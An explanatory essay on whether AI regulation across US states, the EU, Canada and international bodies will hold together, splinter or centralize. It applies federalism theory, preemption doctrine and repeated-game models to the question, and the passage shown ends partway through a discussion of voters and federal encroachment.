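# Will AI regulation across many jurisdictions hold together, splinter or centralize?

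## What would it mean for AI rules to hold together, splinter or centralize?

AI regulation is the set of binding rules on how organizations build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Many governments write these rules at the same time. All fifty US states introduced AI bills in 2025 and 38 enacted some, while Congress had passed no significant AI law, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). The European Union adopted one AI law for its 27 member countries in 2024. Canadian provinces have begun to legislate separately, and the United Nations has created two bodies on AI, neither of which can make rules. A company that sells the same chatbot everywhere must follow rules from many of these governments at once.

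This division of authority may last, it may break into regimes that contradict one another, or a central government may take over most of it. The terms for telling these outcomes apart come mainly from the study of federations.

### Federations and looser unions

In a federation, a central government and regional governments each hold final authority over some matters. A unit is any member government, such as a state, province or canton, and the centre is the body that acts for all the units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) adds that a constitution typically protects this division, so neither level can change it alone. A unitary state can also give powers to its regions, but its legislature can usually take them back at will. A confederation is looser than a federation. Its members can typically leave, they can veto much of what the centre proposes, and the centre's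 decisions bind member governments but not citizens directly.

The United States has the strongest central authority of the three arenas in which governments now write AI rules. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause ranks federal law above state law, and federal agencies can apply that law to a company in any state without a governor's help. But there is little federal AI law for them to apply. Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press in June, in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, that Congress had stalled while states went ahead with rules on chatbots and children, employers' use of AI, and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe.

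The EU is somewhere between a federation and a confederation. An EU regulation binds automatically in every member state, much as a federal statute does in the US, but the European Commission's *Implementing EU law* notes that national agencies may have to carry it out. Van Cleynenbreugel (2024) traces this to Article 291(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which entrusts implementation to the member states. If a country neglects the job, the Commission (the EU's executive) can put pressure on it by opening an infringement procedure, taking it to the EU's Court of Justice and asking for financial sanctions, but these steps do not carry out the regulation.

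The EU depends on its member states to enforce its 2024 AI Act. They had until 2 August 2025 to name the national authorities that would do so. Marcelin (2026) noted in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, written for the European Parliament's research service, that seven months after the deadline the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for 8 of the 27 states. The other 19 may have taken some steps, but no US federal agency has to wait for the states in this way.

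No global body can compel countries to follow AI rules. The UN's Scientific Panel on AI writes assessments and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, but neither regulates or enforces, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The nearest thing to binding international law is a treaty on AI and human rights from the Council of Europe, a 46-member organization separate from the EU. It takes effect only after five signatories, including three Council members, ratify it (formally consent to be bound), according to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* by the AI auditing firm BABL AI. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The EU is not a Council member, so its ratification counts toward the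 five but not the three. Even in force, the treaty would bind only the governments that chose to join.

### Who makes binding AI rules

Rule-making also happens below the level of states and outside these three arenas. In 2021, New York City passed a law regulating AI in hiring (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*). Canada's federal government could have legislated, but a general AI bill died in January 2025, and in June 2026 the government confirmed that it would not table a successor. The remaining Canadian rules are a federal directive on the government's own automated decisions and provincial laws that differ from one another (Etemad, 2026, *SCITUS*). Etemad also summarizes a 2025 comparison by Al-Maamari, which found state-led rules in China and principles-based guidance in the United Kingdom.

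This is roughly how the map looks in December 2026.

| Rule-maker | Binding AI rules | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | No broad AI statute; some narrow provisions | Federal agencies |
| US president | Executive orders that direct federal agencies | The agencies themselves |
| US states | Statutes on chatbots, hiring, developers and other subjects; orders on the state's own use | State officials and courts |
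| US cities | A few local laws, such as New York City's on hiring tools | City agencies |
| European Union | The AI Act | The Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models; national authorities for most other systems |
| EU member states | National measures that name and equip the AI Act's authorities | National authorities |
| Canadian federal government | A directive on its own automated decisions; no general AI statute | Federal institutions |
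| Canadian provinces | Laws on automated decisions, privacy and public-sector AI | Provincial authorities |
| Other national governments | Their own rules, from China's state-led regime to Britain's lighter approach | National authorities |
| Council of Europe | One treaty, not yet in force | Nobody yet |
| United Nations | None | Nobody |

### Preemption, with an invented rule

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is the main legal tool the US federal government could use to take AI rules away from the states. Suppose Congress passes a law requiring developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models, to report any serious safety incident to the government within 15 days. (Several US laws and bills set the threshold for these models at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training.) One state already requires a report within 3 days, and another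 allows 30.

If Congress writes its 15-day rule as a floor, it displaces weaker state rules, such as the 30-day law, and leaves stricter ones, such as the 3-day law, in force. The nonprofit ChangeLab Solutions notes that the Clean Water Act works this way. It lets states set stricter water standards than the federal ones, and states have done so. If Congress writes the rule as a ceiling, it displaces the 3-day law, because no state may require a report in less than 15 days. The 30-day law then hardly matters, since developers must report to the federal government within 15 days anyway.

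Congress often leaves unclear whether a federal law overrides state law, so courts have to infer what it intended. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) describes two grounds for finding that federal law prevails. Federal law may fill the whole field, in which case even a state rule identical to the federal one is invalid. Or the two laws may conflict, either because nobody can obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do.

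The Service illustrates impossibility with an example from the Supreme Court. If a federal law banned the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state banned those with less than 8%, no avocado could be sold legally under both. The three reporting deadlines don't conflict in this way, because a developer that always reports within 3 days meets all of them. Complying with both federal and state law would be impossible if federal law also forbade publishing any incident for 10 days, to keep attackers from exploiting it, and a state required publication within 3.

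The outcome of the obstruction test is much harder to predict. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal safety rules deliberately gave carmakers a choice among kinds of crash protection. The Supreme Court held that a state-law claim over a missing driver's airbag would defeat that choice, so the federal rule worked as a ceiling even though the statute did not expressly displace the claim. Eleven years later the Court let a similar claim about seatbelts go ahead because it thought the choice there mattered less to the regulators.

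The US president has tried to act against state AI laws without waiting for Congress, and the attempt is still in dispute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (29 November 2026) covers EPIC, which has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025.

### Three outcomes and how to recognize them

Laws that differ across jurisdictions are fragmented only if one product cannot comply with all of them, or if compliance costs far more than it would under one common rule. The 10-day ban and the 3-day duty meet the first condition. The second condition is a matter of degree. For example, if fifty states each required the same report, but on their own form and with their own definition of "incident", their laws would not contradict one another, but compliance could still be very expensive.

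Etemad estimates that a separate assessment for each Canadian jurisdiction takes 12 to 16 weeks of work and produces three to five disconnected sets of documents. Etemad's company shares its name with the compliance framework that the paper recommends, so the estimate is better treated as a sign that the burden is real than as a measurement of it.

To tell whether AI rules are holding together, splintering or centralizing, one can combine three signs: how many conflicting duties fall on a single product, who enforces the rules, and whether individual jurisdictions may still set stricter rules than the central authority.

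AI rules hold together if conflicts stay few, the centre and the units both enforce, and units can still legislate for more protection than the centre offers. They splinter if conflicts accumulate and each unit enforces its own law by its own reading, with no effective common rule to resolve the conflicts. Units can then go further, but they can also go in opposite directions. AI rules centralize if rule-making or enforcement shifts lastingly from the units to the centre. Conflicts then become rare because there is one rule, the centre increasingly does the enforcing, and units can no longer exceed that rule. A federal ban on state laws that expires after a few years might turn out to be a pause rather than centralization.

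The signs may conflict, because rule-making and enforcement can be centralized to different degrees. For US nutrition labels, rule-making is centralized but enforcement is shared, since Congress wrote the rules and states may enforce them but not change them (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*). In the EU, enforcement has been moving toward the centre. In March 2026, Marcelin described a proposal to give the Commission's AI Office supervision of AI systems inside very large online platforms, and of systems whose provider also made the underlying model. By August, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed both groups under the AI Office. A comparison of legal duties alone would miss this shift. A common text can also splinter in practice if 27 national authorities interpret it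 differently, even though the duties on paper would not conflict.

### Two kinds of central capture

People use "capture" for two dangers. One is that the centre takes over authority that belongs to its member jurisdictions. The Anti-Federalists, who opposed the US Constitution in 1787, feared that the new federal government would gradually do this to the states. The other is that a single interest group gains control of the centre, and so of everyone's rules. James Madison, who defended the Constitution, thought a large union gave some protection against this, because a faction would find it easier to take over one state than all of them.

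The Anti-Federalists' danger depends on which level of government decides, and Madison's depends on whose interest the decision serves, so either can occur without the other. In the late 1980s, food manufacturers lobbied Congress for a single national labeling law. Legislators responded with tough rules and gave the states power to enforce them, so the centre gained authority and the industry got uniformity without weak rules. Conversely, an industry might dominate a weak federal regulator while the states keep their full powers. The damage would be limited, because any state could still act.

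The combination is worse than either danger alone, because if an interest group writes the ceiling, no other government in the federation can correct it. Madison's protection against faction also weakens as the central government gains authority, since a faction that prevails there gets its way across the whole federation.

### Why the levels may differ by subject

AI regulation can centralize in some areas and not in others. A draft federal bill of June 2026 would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In March, the White House recommended that Congress override some state AI laws but leave in place states' general child-protection laws and consumer-protection law, according to the law firm Cooley's *White House Releases AI Regulatory Blueprint* (2026). Under plans like these,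 rules for building models would centralize, while states would keep many of the rules for using them.

Fu and Phillips-Robins make an economic argument for that split. They start from the principle that each issue belongs with the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its own policy. Model development fits a national government better on this test. A developer trains a model once, at great expense, and then serves it to each customer cheaply. If a state forces a change in the model itself, the developer may well make the change for everybody, and people elsewhere share the cost without having had a vote. National security is another reason to regulate development nationally, because the federal government has expertise there that no state can match.

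The argument is about where rules would work best, which is not always where they end up. California's law on advanced models took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers to publish risk assessments, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to the policy group Center Forward (2026). Fu and Phillips-Robins themselves accept that states may reasonably step in when Congress is gridlocked, perhaps to force it to act. Duties to publish also affect other jurisdictions less than duties to change a model, since a developer can often write one document for several governments.

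Businesses that use AI are a different case because a landlord, a hospital or a bank's mortgage desk deals with people in a particular place, under state law that mostly predates AI. New York City's law forbids employers to use automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year, and an employer can follow it for jobs in New York without changing how it hires in Texas. The case for local rules is weaker when a national chain runs the same software in every branch, or when a state puts duties on the software's maker. Colorado's 2024 law, which set requirements for developers as well as for the businesses that use their systems, drew much of the criticism from supporters of preemption.

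Government's own use of AI is the easiest area to leave to individual states. When a state tells its agencies how to buy and use AI, its rules cannot conflict with those another state sets for its own agencies. This may be why so much early activity was in this area. Thirteen states had issued executive orders by January 2025, mostly on state governments' own use of AI, according to Faveri and colleagues. In 2025, more than 40 states introduced some 250 bills on the subject, according to the National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026).

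The differences can still affect vendors, because the state orders do not share a definition of AI. The EU has gone further toward a common rule, since the AI Act also covers public bodies. Even there, who enforces the rules depends partly on which body uses the AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU watchdog, enforces the Act's bans and transparency rules for AI that EU institutions use, while national authorities oversee most other systems, including those of national governments.

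## Why is shared authority hard to keep stable?

A government that shares power can usually gain something by breaking the rules a little. A state can leave a costly common rule unenforced and still benefit from its neighbours' enforcement. Federal officials can take over a decision that belongs to the states and get the credit for it. A constitution may forbid both, but its clauses restrain nobody unless some politicians find it in their interest to uphold them. Filippov, Ordeshook and Shvetsova (2004), in *Designing Federalism*, call clauses without that support "parchment barriers". Theorists call rules self-enforcing if every government has its own reasons to keep them, and much of the theory of federalism is about when that happens.

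A federation can count as stable here even if power shifts between its levels of government. In 1902 the US national government raised about 60 cents for every dollar that states and localities raised, and a century later it raised about a dollar. Filippov and colleagues still count the United States as stable, apart from the Civil War, because changes like this one happened under established rules. So AI rules could centralize without any federation breaking down.

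### A bargain between politicians

In a 1964 book, William Riker argued that federations begin as bargains between leaders (summarized in Volden 2004, *Origin, Operation, and Significance*). One group of leaders wants to govern more territory but would rather not conquer it, so they offer their neighbours a union in which each keeps some authority of its own. The neighbours accept because they fear a common enemy or hope to share in the gains of expansion.

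Many scholars rejected the claim that a federation needs a military threat to succeed. In *Riker and Federalism*, Filippov (2005) complains that they dismissed the general theory along with it. That theory holds that federal institutions come from the choices of individual politicians, so predicting whether a federation will last means looking at what those politicians stand to gain.

Ziblatt (2004), in *Rethinking The Origins of Federalism*, disputes how voluntary the bargain is. Ziblatt compared the nineteenth-century unifications of Germany and Italy and found coercion alongside cooperation in both. Ziblatt argues that Germany became a federation because its states already had parliaments and working administrations that could deliver what the new country needed. Most of the Italian states didn't, and the new kingdom absorbed them. Of the 17 European cases Ziblatt counts, only Switzerland,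 Germany and Austria became federations, and in all three the units already had their own parliaments, constitutions and administrations.

Capacity probably matters for AI rules too. A US state with its own AI statute and lawyers to enforce it can use them to bargain with Washington. An EU country that hasn't yet named its AI authority is in a weaker position to object if the Commission offers to do that authority's work.

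According to the reference entry *Riker, William H* (2022), Riker thought that the US Constitution pushed power toward the centre from the beginning and that political parties were the only check on this.

### Two dilemmas with one set of powers

de Figueiredo (2005), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, an article with Barry Weingast, takes up a design problem that Riker had stressed. The centre needs enough authority to provide what the units can't provide alone and to police them, but not so much that it takes over everything. de Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast (2007), in *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia*, put this as two dilemmas. If the centre is too strong, it may overwhelm the units. If it is too weak, the units free-ride on one another until the system falls apart. And easing either problem makes the other worse.

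Suppose Congress leaves the states to enforce the invented federal rule that developers must report serious AI incidents within 15 days. Enforcement costs money, and a state known for it may lose a developer's next office to a more lenient one, so some states will quietly let late reports pass. Congress could respond by letting a federal agency audit the states' files and take cases away from states that handle them badly. This would probably work against the lax states, but the agency could also use the same powers to impose its own definition of "serious incident" everywhere, or to take a case away from a state that was being too tough on a well-connected company.

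If Congress responds to this danger by requiring most states to consent before each audit, the agency can no longer bully states, but the states with the most to hide can vote the audits down.

Bednar (1997), in *Federalisms*, distinguishes several kinds of misconduct that strain a federation. The centre encroaches when it acts in matters reserved to the units. A unit shirks when it fails to do its share under the common rules, and it shifts burdens when it adopts policies whose costs fall mainly on other units. In Bednar's account, officials do all of these because their voters reward them for what they deliver themselves and give them no credit for what other governments accomplish.

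### How long can units cooperate without a centre?

If the units could enforce cooperation among themselves, they would not need a powerful centre. A simple game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, shows when they can. Jonathan Bendor and Dilip Mookherjee analysed this version of the game in 1987, and de Figueiredo and Weingast built on it.

There are n units. Every year, each decides whether to contribute to a common project, at a cost of 1. A contribution produces benefits worth θ in total, which all n units share equally, so each receives θ/n. Two conditions make this a dilemma:

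- θ is greater than 1, so everybody is better off if all contribute.
- θ/n is less than 1, so a unit gets back less than it pays from its own contribution and does better in any single year by keeping its money.

With six units and θ = 1.2, each contribution of 1 gives every unit 0.2. If all six contribute, each receives 1.2 and ends up 0.2 ahead. A unit that stops contributing still receives 1.0 from the other five, so it ends up 1.0 ahead that year.

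The others can respond in later years. The harshest response is to stop contributing permanently once anyone fails to contribute, after which everybody gets 0. Whether this threat works depends on how much the units care about the future. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of receiving 1 next year. Losing 1 in every future year is then equivalent to losing δ + δ² + δ³ + ... = δ/(1 − δ) today.

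A unit that shirks saves its payment of 1 but loses its own share of what that payment would have produced, so its gain is 1 − θ/n. From the next year on it loses the θ − 1 that it would have earned from cooperation. Cooperation lasts if the loss is at least as large as the gain:

(θ − 1) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − θ/n

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms with δ on the left gives δ(θ − θ/n) ≥ 1 − θ/n. Multiplying by n and then dividing by θ(n − 1) gives the threshold:

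δ ≥ (n − θ) / (θ(n − 1))

The table shows the smallest δ at which cooperation lasts. The group sizes include those of the EU (27) and the United States (50), but the values of θ are illustrations, not measurements of any real federation.

| Value of a contribution | 2 units | 6 units | 27 units | 50 units | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1.1 | 0.818 | 0.891 | 0.906 | 0.907 | 0.909 |
| θ = 1.2 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.827 | 0.830 | 0.833 |
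| θ = 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.654 | 0.660 | 0.667 |

In the table, cooperation gets harder as units join, which is a standard explanation for why groups need a central enforcer, but the effect fades quickly. With θ = 1.2, going from 2 units to 6 raises the threshold by 0.133, while going from 27 to 50 raises it by only 0.003. The threshold levels off at 1/θ because a shirker's only loss in the first year is its share of its own contribution. With 27 units that share is already about 0.04, so adding members can't reduce it much further.

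The value of cooperation, θ, matters at any size. With 50 units, raising θ from 1.2 to 1.5 lowers the threshold from 0.830 to 0.660. A common enemy, as in Riker's military threat, can make θ large.

Permanent punishment is an extreme assumption, but temporary punishment has to last long enough to outweigh the gain from shirking. With 27 units, θ = 1.2 and δ = 0.9, a shirker gains about 0.96 immediately and loses 0.2 in each year of punishment, so the others would have to withhold cooperation for eight years to deter it. If θ is 1.5, three years are enough.

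### When more members help

Bednar's model has nearly the same structure but implies the opposite about size. Each government receives a fixed amount β from every other government's full compliance, however many governments there are. Bednar counts the centre as one of them, because it can also break the rules. A government that ignores the rules entirely gains 1 for its own voters. When every government can see what the others do, full compliance lasts if β is at least 1/(nδ − δ + 1), which gets easier to meet as the number of governments, n, grows.

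The two models are really the same game with one difference. If one puts β in place of θ/n in the threshold above, the result is Bednar's condition. In the table, θ stays fixed, so each unit's share of a contribution shrinks as units join. In Bednar's model the share stays fixed, so the total value of a contribution grows. With two governments and β = 0.6 the threshold for δ is 0.667, exactly as in the row for θ = 1.2. With six governments it falls to 0.133 in Bednar's model, and with 50 to 0.014. (These numbers are illustrations too.)

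So whether size helps depends on whether new members dilute the benefits, and for AI rules it could go either way. If several states agree to accept the same safety report from a developer, each new member gives companies in the others one more market they can enter without new paperwork, and no state loses anything. That is close to Bednar's assumption. But if the benefit comes from making a developer fix a dangerous model that it sells everywhere, the first regulator to succeed protects everyone and the twentieth adds little. An extra contribution is then worth less in a larger group, and the table is a better guide.

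### Disputes that nobody caused

In Bednar's model of federations, disputes break out even though all the governments have identical preferences. Bednar finds it unsatisfying to blame failed federations on regional differences, as people often do, because countries choose federation precisely when their regions differ, and German and French speakers share Switzerland without much trouble.

Shared authority is hard to keep stable because governments can't observe one another's conduct directly. They see how well the union as a whole is doing, which depends on luck as well as effort. A poor result may mean that a government passed a strict law and barely enforced it, or that it enforced the law properly and was unlucky. To deter cheating, the governments agree that if the overall result falls below a threshold, they will all stop cooperating for a fixed period and then start again. Bednar takes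 this idea from work on cartels by the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter. When prices fall, members of a cartel can't tell whether one of them has secretly been selling more or customers have been buying less.

When governments can see exactly what the others do, the threat of punishment is enough and nobody has to carry it out. When luck also affects the total, it sometimes falls below the threshold although nobody has cheated more than the others expected. The governments can't forgive a bad year, even if they all suspect bad luck, because then cheating would be safe. If the chance of a false alarm were 5% a year, they would fall out about once in every twenty years of cooperation with nobody to blame. A lower threshold would make false alarms rarer but would also let more cheating go unpunished.

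Governments also settle on doing somewhat less than the rules require, because a government that slightly reduces its effort gains for certain and only slightly raises the chance of punishment. Bednar calls this shortfall slippage. *Is Full Compliance Possible?* (Bednar 2006) gives general conditions under which slippage is unavoidable, and they cover public goods and compliance with treaties.

Shirking is also harder to detect when more governments share authority, an effect the earlier table leaves out. Suppose luck typically moves each government's results by 0.2 in either direction, independently of the others. With two governments, luck typically moves the total by about 0.28, so if one of them shirks completely (a drop of 1), the other will notice. With fifty, luck typically moves the total by about 1.4, so one government's shirking is hard to distinguish from bad luck.

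This problem is severe for AI rules. If a country's count of reported AI incidents doubles, its regulator may be lax, companies may be reporting more honestly, or more people may be using AI. Other governments would struggle to tell which.

### What the centre can take when leaving is expensive

One good reason to have a central auditor is that it can look at each unit separately. In the model of de Figueiredo and Weingast, the centre collects contributions, uses them for the common project and fines the units that it catches shirking. The fine deters a unit if, multiplied by the chance of being caught, it is more than the unit saves by shirking. If the centre catches one shirker in five, the fine must be over five times that saving. The European Commission can easily see that a country has failed to name an AI authority, but it is much harder to see that a country has named one, given it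 two employees and never let it open a case.

But the centre could then keep too much of the money, or fine units that did nothing wrong. Suppose each unit contributes 1 a year and the centre spends a part x of it on the common project, which gives the unit a benefit of θx. A unit that can leave freely will stay only if θx is at least 1, so x must be at least 1/θ. The centre keeps 1 − x every year. It could instead keep the entire contribution once, after which all the units would leave. It will not do this if x is at most its discount factor δ. If x is higher, its yearly share is too small to be worth waiting for.

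With θ = 1.2 and δ = 0.9, any x between 0.833 and 0.9 can last, so the centre keeps between 10% and about 17%. If δ is below 1/θ, no x satisfies both sides. The threshold without a centre levelled off at the same value, 1/θ. So whenever the units can trust a centre in this model, they could also have cooperated without one, provided they could see who was contributing. A centre is worth the share it keeps only if it can see what the units can't, or if it gets more out of the same money.

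Leaving may bring losses of its own, such as a war, a lost market or a decade of negotiations. If a unit in the example would lose 0.5 by leaving, it will put up with a loss of up to 0.05 a year to stay, because at δ = 0.9 a permanent loss of 0.05 a year is worth 0.5 today. The lowest x that it accepts falls from 0.833 to about 0.79, and the centre can keep nearly 21%. If departing units must pay the centre, the least that the centre will settle for also rises, from 10% to 14.5%, because it has less to fear from their leaving. The centre can take more from units that would find it harder to leave, and it gains from making departure harder for all of them.

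No government can leave only the AI part of a federation. A US state that dislikes a federal AI law can't leave the union at all. An EU country can escape the AI Act only by leaving the EU, which hardly any government would do over AI. So the threat of leaving gives states and member countries almost no protection against AI rules they dislike. By contrast, countries that have only signed a treaty can usually withdraw without losing much.

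The units can still resist together without leaving, but only if they agree on when the centre has gone too far. De Figueiredo and Weingast think an important function of a constitution is to define that limit, so that the units all react to the same violation. If half the states see a federal ban on state AI laws as an intrusion and the other half welcome it, federal officials have little reason to fear joint resistance.

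### Where AI rules do not fit the game

For AI rules, contributing means enforcing a common standard, which requires staff and can drive away investment. *Second Generation Fiscal Federalism* (Weingast, 2007) explains that governments that are bad for business risk losing capital and workers to other areas, and tax revenue with them. Weingast regards this pressure as mostly healthy because it discourages corruption and favours to monopolies. But it also tempts governments to go easy on an AI company that might move.

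The game fits the EU better than the United States because it starts only after everybody has agreed on what counts as a contribution. EU countries have a common standard that they can fail to enforce, while the US states have no common AI law to enforce.

Frequent changes in the law would make cooperation harder, because δ also depends on how likely the standard is to last another year. Suppose that governments are perfectly patient but there is a 20% chance each year that legislators will scrap the standard. Then δ is 0.8, and with θ = 1.2 the largest group that can cooperate is six. For a technology that changes as fast as AI, a 20% chance doesn't seem far-fetched. If everybody knows which year will be the last, cooperation fails from the start. Nobody has a reason to contribute in the final year, so the threat of ending cooperation then can't deter anyone from defecting the year before,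 and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

The units in the game are also all alike, while California is home to several of the leading AI developers and most states have none. A large unit may contribute regardless of what the others do. If its enforcement produces benefits worth 5 in total and it receives a quarter of them, it gets 1.25 for a cost of 1. A unit that receives 2% would get only 0.10 for the same cost, so it will leave enforcement to the large one. The small units then free-ride, but the standard survives.

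Punishment is another weak point. If one state stopped enforcing a common rule on incident reports, it's hard to imagine the other 49 abandoning theirs in response. Doing so would harm their own residents, and a state attorney general has reasons to enforce a popular law whatever other states do. This makes common rules sturdier than the game suggests, but it also gives a state that shirks less to fear.

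The largest gap is that a unit in the game can only do too little. A real state can also defect by being too strict. Suppose the common standard requires developers to publish a safety report, and one state also requires them to retrain any model that fails a test of the state's own design. As Fu and Phillips-Robins pointed out, the cost of such a change spreads to customers elsewhere, so this is burden-shifting. (They may also get a safer model out of it, so it isn't always clear whether a strict state is exploiting the others or doing their work for them.)

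The threat that keeps states cooperating does not deter a state that wants stricter rules. If the other states stopped enforcing the common standard, this would hardly trouble the strict state, and might persuade its voters that they need their own law even more. To prevent such a law, the other states have to ask the central authority to limit how strict any state's law can be.

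## How do safeguards keep governments within their bounds?

A central authority that can limit how strict its members' laws may be can also use that power for its own ends, so a federation has to restrain the centre as well as the members. *A Political Theory of Federalism* (Bednar, Eskridge and Ferejohn, 2001) warns that if members distrust the centre or one another, they lose enthusiasm for the federation and some may leave.

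Safeguards are institutions that penalize a government for overstepping its bounds. *The Robust Federation* (Bednar 2008) sets out a theory of how they work together. Courts, parties and voters respond to different offences, punish with different severity and fail in different circumstances, so it helps to compare who acts, what prompts them to act and which offences they can detect.

### Retaliation

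Governments can punish one another directly, for example by refusing to cooperate. Bednar (2008), in *The Safeguards of Federalism*, calls retaliation the natural sanction in any federation, but it also harms the governments that use it, so it does not deter minor breaches. Suppose two states accept each other's safety reports from AI developers, and one enforces its rules laxly. If the other loses 1 a year from the laxity but would lose 5 a year by ending the agreement, it will probably put up with the laxity, and the lax state knows this. If it lost 20 a year from the laxity, its threat to end the agreement would be believable. So retaliation can restrain large, visible cases of encroachment, shirking or burden-shifting, but not everyday ones.

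It also tends to escalate, ultimately to secession or civil war, because each side answers the last penalty with a bigger one. Bednar connects these problems with James Madison's criticism of the Articles of Confederation, the first US constitution, under which Congress could ask the states for money but could not make them pay. On this reading, a federal constitution both divides powers and sets a common procedure for punishing breaches, so that the injured governments don't have to do it themselves.

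Such a procedure doesn't end retaliation. According to *Agonistic Federalism*, a law review article, intense hostility between the federal government and the states had long seemed to be over, but it picked up suddenly in the first six months of the second Trump presidency.

### Seats and vetoes in the centre

Structural safeguards make the centre's decisions depend on people who represent the units. They take effect when enough of these representatives dislike a proposal. The penalty is mild, since the proposal fails or its sponsors have to change it. The main US examples are the states' equal representation in the Senate and the Electoral College, which chooses the president state by state. In 1954 the legal scholar Herbert Wechsler argued that the states had such a large part in choosing the national government that Congress was unlikely to intrude on their authority, and the Supreme Court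 had little need to protect them from it.

These devices mainly guard against encroachment. They can't prevent shirking, because a state can neglect a duty without anyone's vote. They also can't stop a state legislature from passing a law whose costs fall on other states, though they may stop a group of states from getting Congress to shift costs onto others for their benefit. A veto that keeps Congress from taking over a field also makes it harder for Congress to correct a state that is harming the others.

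The Senate is a weaker safeguard than it was in 1787, when the Constitution let state legislatures choose senators. Filippov and colleagues list the switch to direct election among the important changes to the original design. A senator now answers to the same voters as the state's governor, but not to the state government. The EU's Council is a stronger safeguard because ministers from the national governments vote on laws there. But a veto over new laws does not restrain a president who acts by executive order, or a European Commission that interprets an existing law too broadly.

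Legal limits on central governments may matter less than Americans tend to assume. Young (2017), in *What Can Europe Tell Us About the Future of American Federalism?*, notes that the EU can regulate at least as many subjects as Washington can (a 2001 directive covers the use of ladders at work), yet most observers consider it much less centralized. Young thinks this is partly because European lawyers read grants of power less aggressively than American lawyers do, but mostly because the member states have far more administrative capacity than the EU institutions and Europeans identify mainly with their own countries.

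If Young is right, the text of the AI Act is a poor guide to how much autonomy member states will keep. Better indicators would be how many companies the Commission's AI Office supervises and whether it has the staff to supervise them well.

### Parties that need their local politicians

Larry Kramer, another legal scholar, defended Wechsler's conclusion in 2000 but argued that political parties protect the states more than the Senate does. National candidates need state and local politicians to campaign for them, so a member of Congress who strips state officials of their powers hurts useful allies. When that threatens the prospects of others in the party, they can withhold an endorsement or block the member's career. These penalties hurt the politician but do little damage to the federation.

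Filippov and colleagues put the party system at the centre of their theory. They distinguish three levels of constitutional design. The first covers the explicitly federal clauses, such as those on secession or on which law prevails. The second covers the structure of the national government, including its courts and executive. The third, which designers usually neglect, covers the rules that shape politicians' careers, such as the units' own political institutions and the election laws that shape parties. They consider the third level crucial because it can give politicians a personal reason to uphold the other two.

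Ideally, these rules produce integrated parties, in which national and local politicians need one another to win. Such parties can catch offences that the Senate can't. A governor who hopes to run for president has a reason not to sign a law that pushes costs onto voters in other states, and a party that promises a common standard nationally has some reason to be embarrassed when a state government doesn't enforce it. The number of elective offices, which Filippov and colleagues compare across federations, also matters. The more levels of office there are between a town council and the national legislature, the more politicians have a stake in both local and national politics.

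Party loyalty can also work in the centre's favour. If one party holds the national government and most of the states, a governor may find it safer to give way to the president than to defend the state's powers. Bednar's lecture slides, *A Complexity View of Institutions*, list an "overly aligned party system" and a system of personal loyalty among the sources of failure. According to *Can federalism constrain authoritarianism?* (2026), federalism can even become a "transmission belt" for the centre's policies when units depend on the centre for money, the centre has captured the courts, or the national government controls the units' elections.

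Defenders of the party thesis can reply that in an integrated party, national and unit-level politicians depend on each other. A party whose national leaders pick every candidate is centralized rather than integrated, so its failure to protect the units doesn't count against the theory. The definition is fair, but an integrated party can become centralized without any change in the law, and the theory is then of little use to the units.

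Bednar responds partly by relying on other safeguards and partly by appealing to politicians. The Ford School's *Can federalism help overcome polarization?* (2026) reports that at an October 2025 summit in Utah, attended by 50 legislative leaders of both parties from 16 states, Bednar called on policymakers to reject partisanship. By the standards of this literature, an appeal is a weak remedy because it doesn't change what politicians stand to gain.

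### When voters punish, and when they reward

Madison expected the public to restrain the federal government. In *Federalist* 46 he wrote that the ultimate authority "resides in the people alone", whatever the ambitions of the governments. Voters can punish politicians severely by ending their careers, but only for offences that they notice and recognize as offences.

*An Identity-Based Theory of Federalism* (Bednar, 2007) argues that as people watch governments quarrel over their powers, they may come to agree on what would be a major transgression, while leaving smaller disputes to the courts and other institutions. Weingast puts even more weight on such agreement, because without it a government can wrong one group of citizens and share the proceeds with another. This suggests that a federal ban on state AI laws would meet less resistance if it exempted laws that voters in every state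 like, such as those protecting children.

Voters may defend their state's authority even against federal policies they like. *The Populist Safeguards of Federalism* suggests several motives. Voters may fear that a welcome federal law will lead to unwelcome ones, or they may trust state officials more and find them easier to control. Some also respect federalism enough to give up a policy they want.

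Voters do much less to prevent shirking and burden-shifting, because the voters who could punish a state government are the ones who benefit. Residents save money when their state neglects a common duty, and when it shifts burdens, they get a policy whose burden falls on people elsewhere.

Elections can even encourage encroachment. Bednar, in *Credit Assignment and Federal Encroachment*, models a national government that wants to be re-elected and whose voters judge it by results, without knowing exactly which government produced them. Suppose voters will keep the government if results reach 8 on some scale. If it sticks to its own tasks, results average 7 and are equally likely to fall anywhere between 5 and 9. If it moves into the states' field, where it is less competent, they average only 4, but they range from −6 to 14, because luck and the states' own work now affect what it can claim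 credit for. (Bednar's example supplies the 7, the 4 and the 8. The ranges are invented.)

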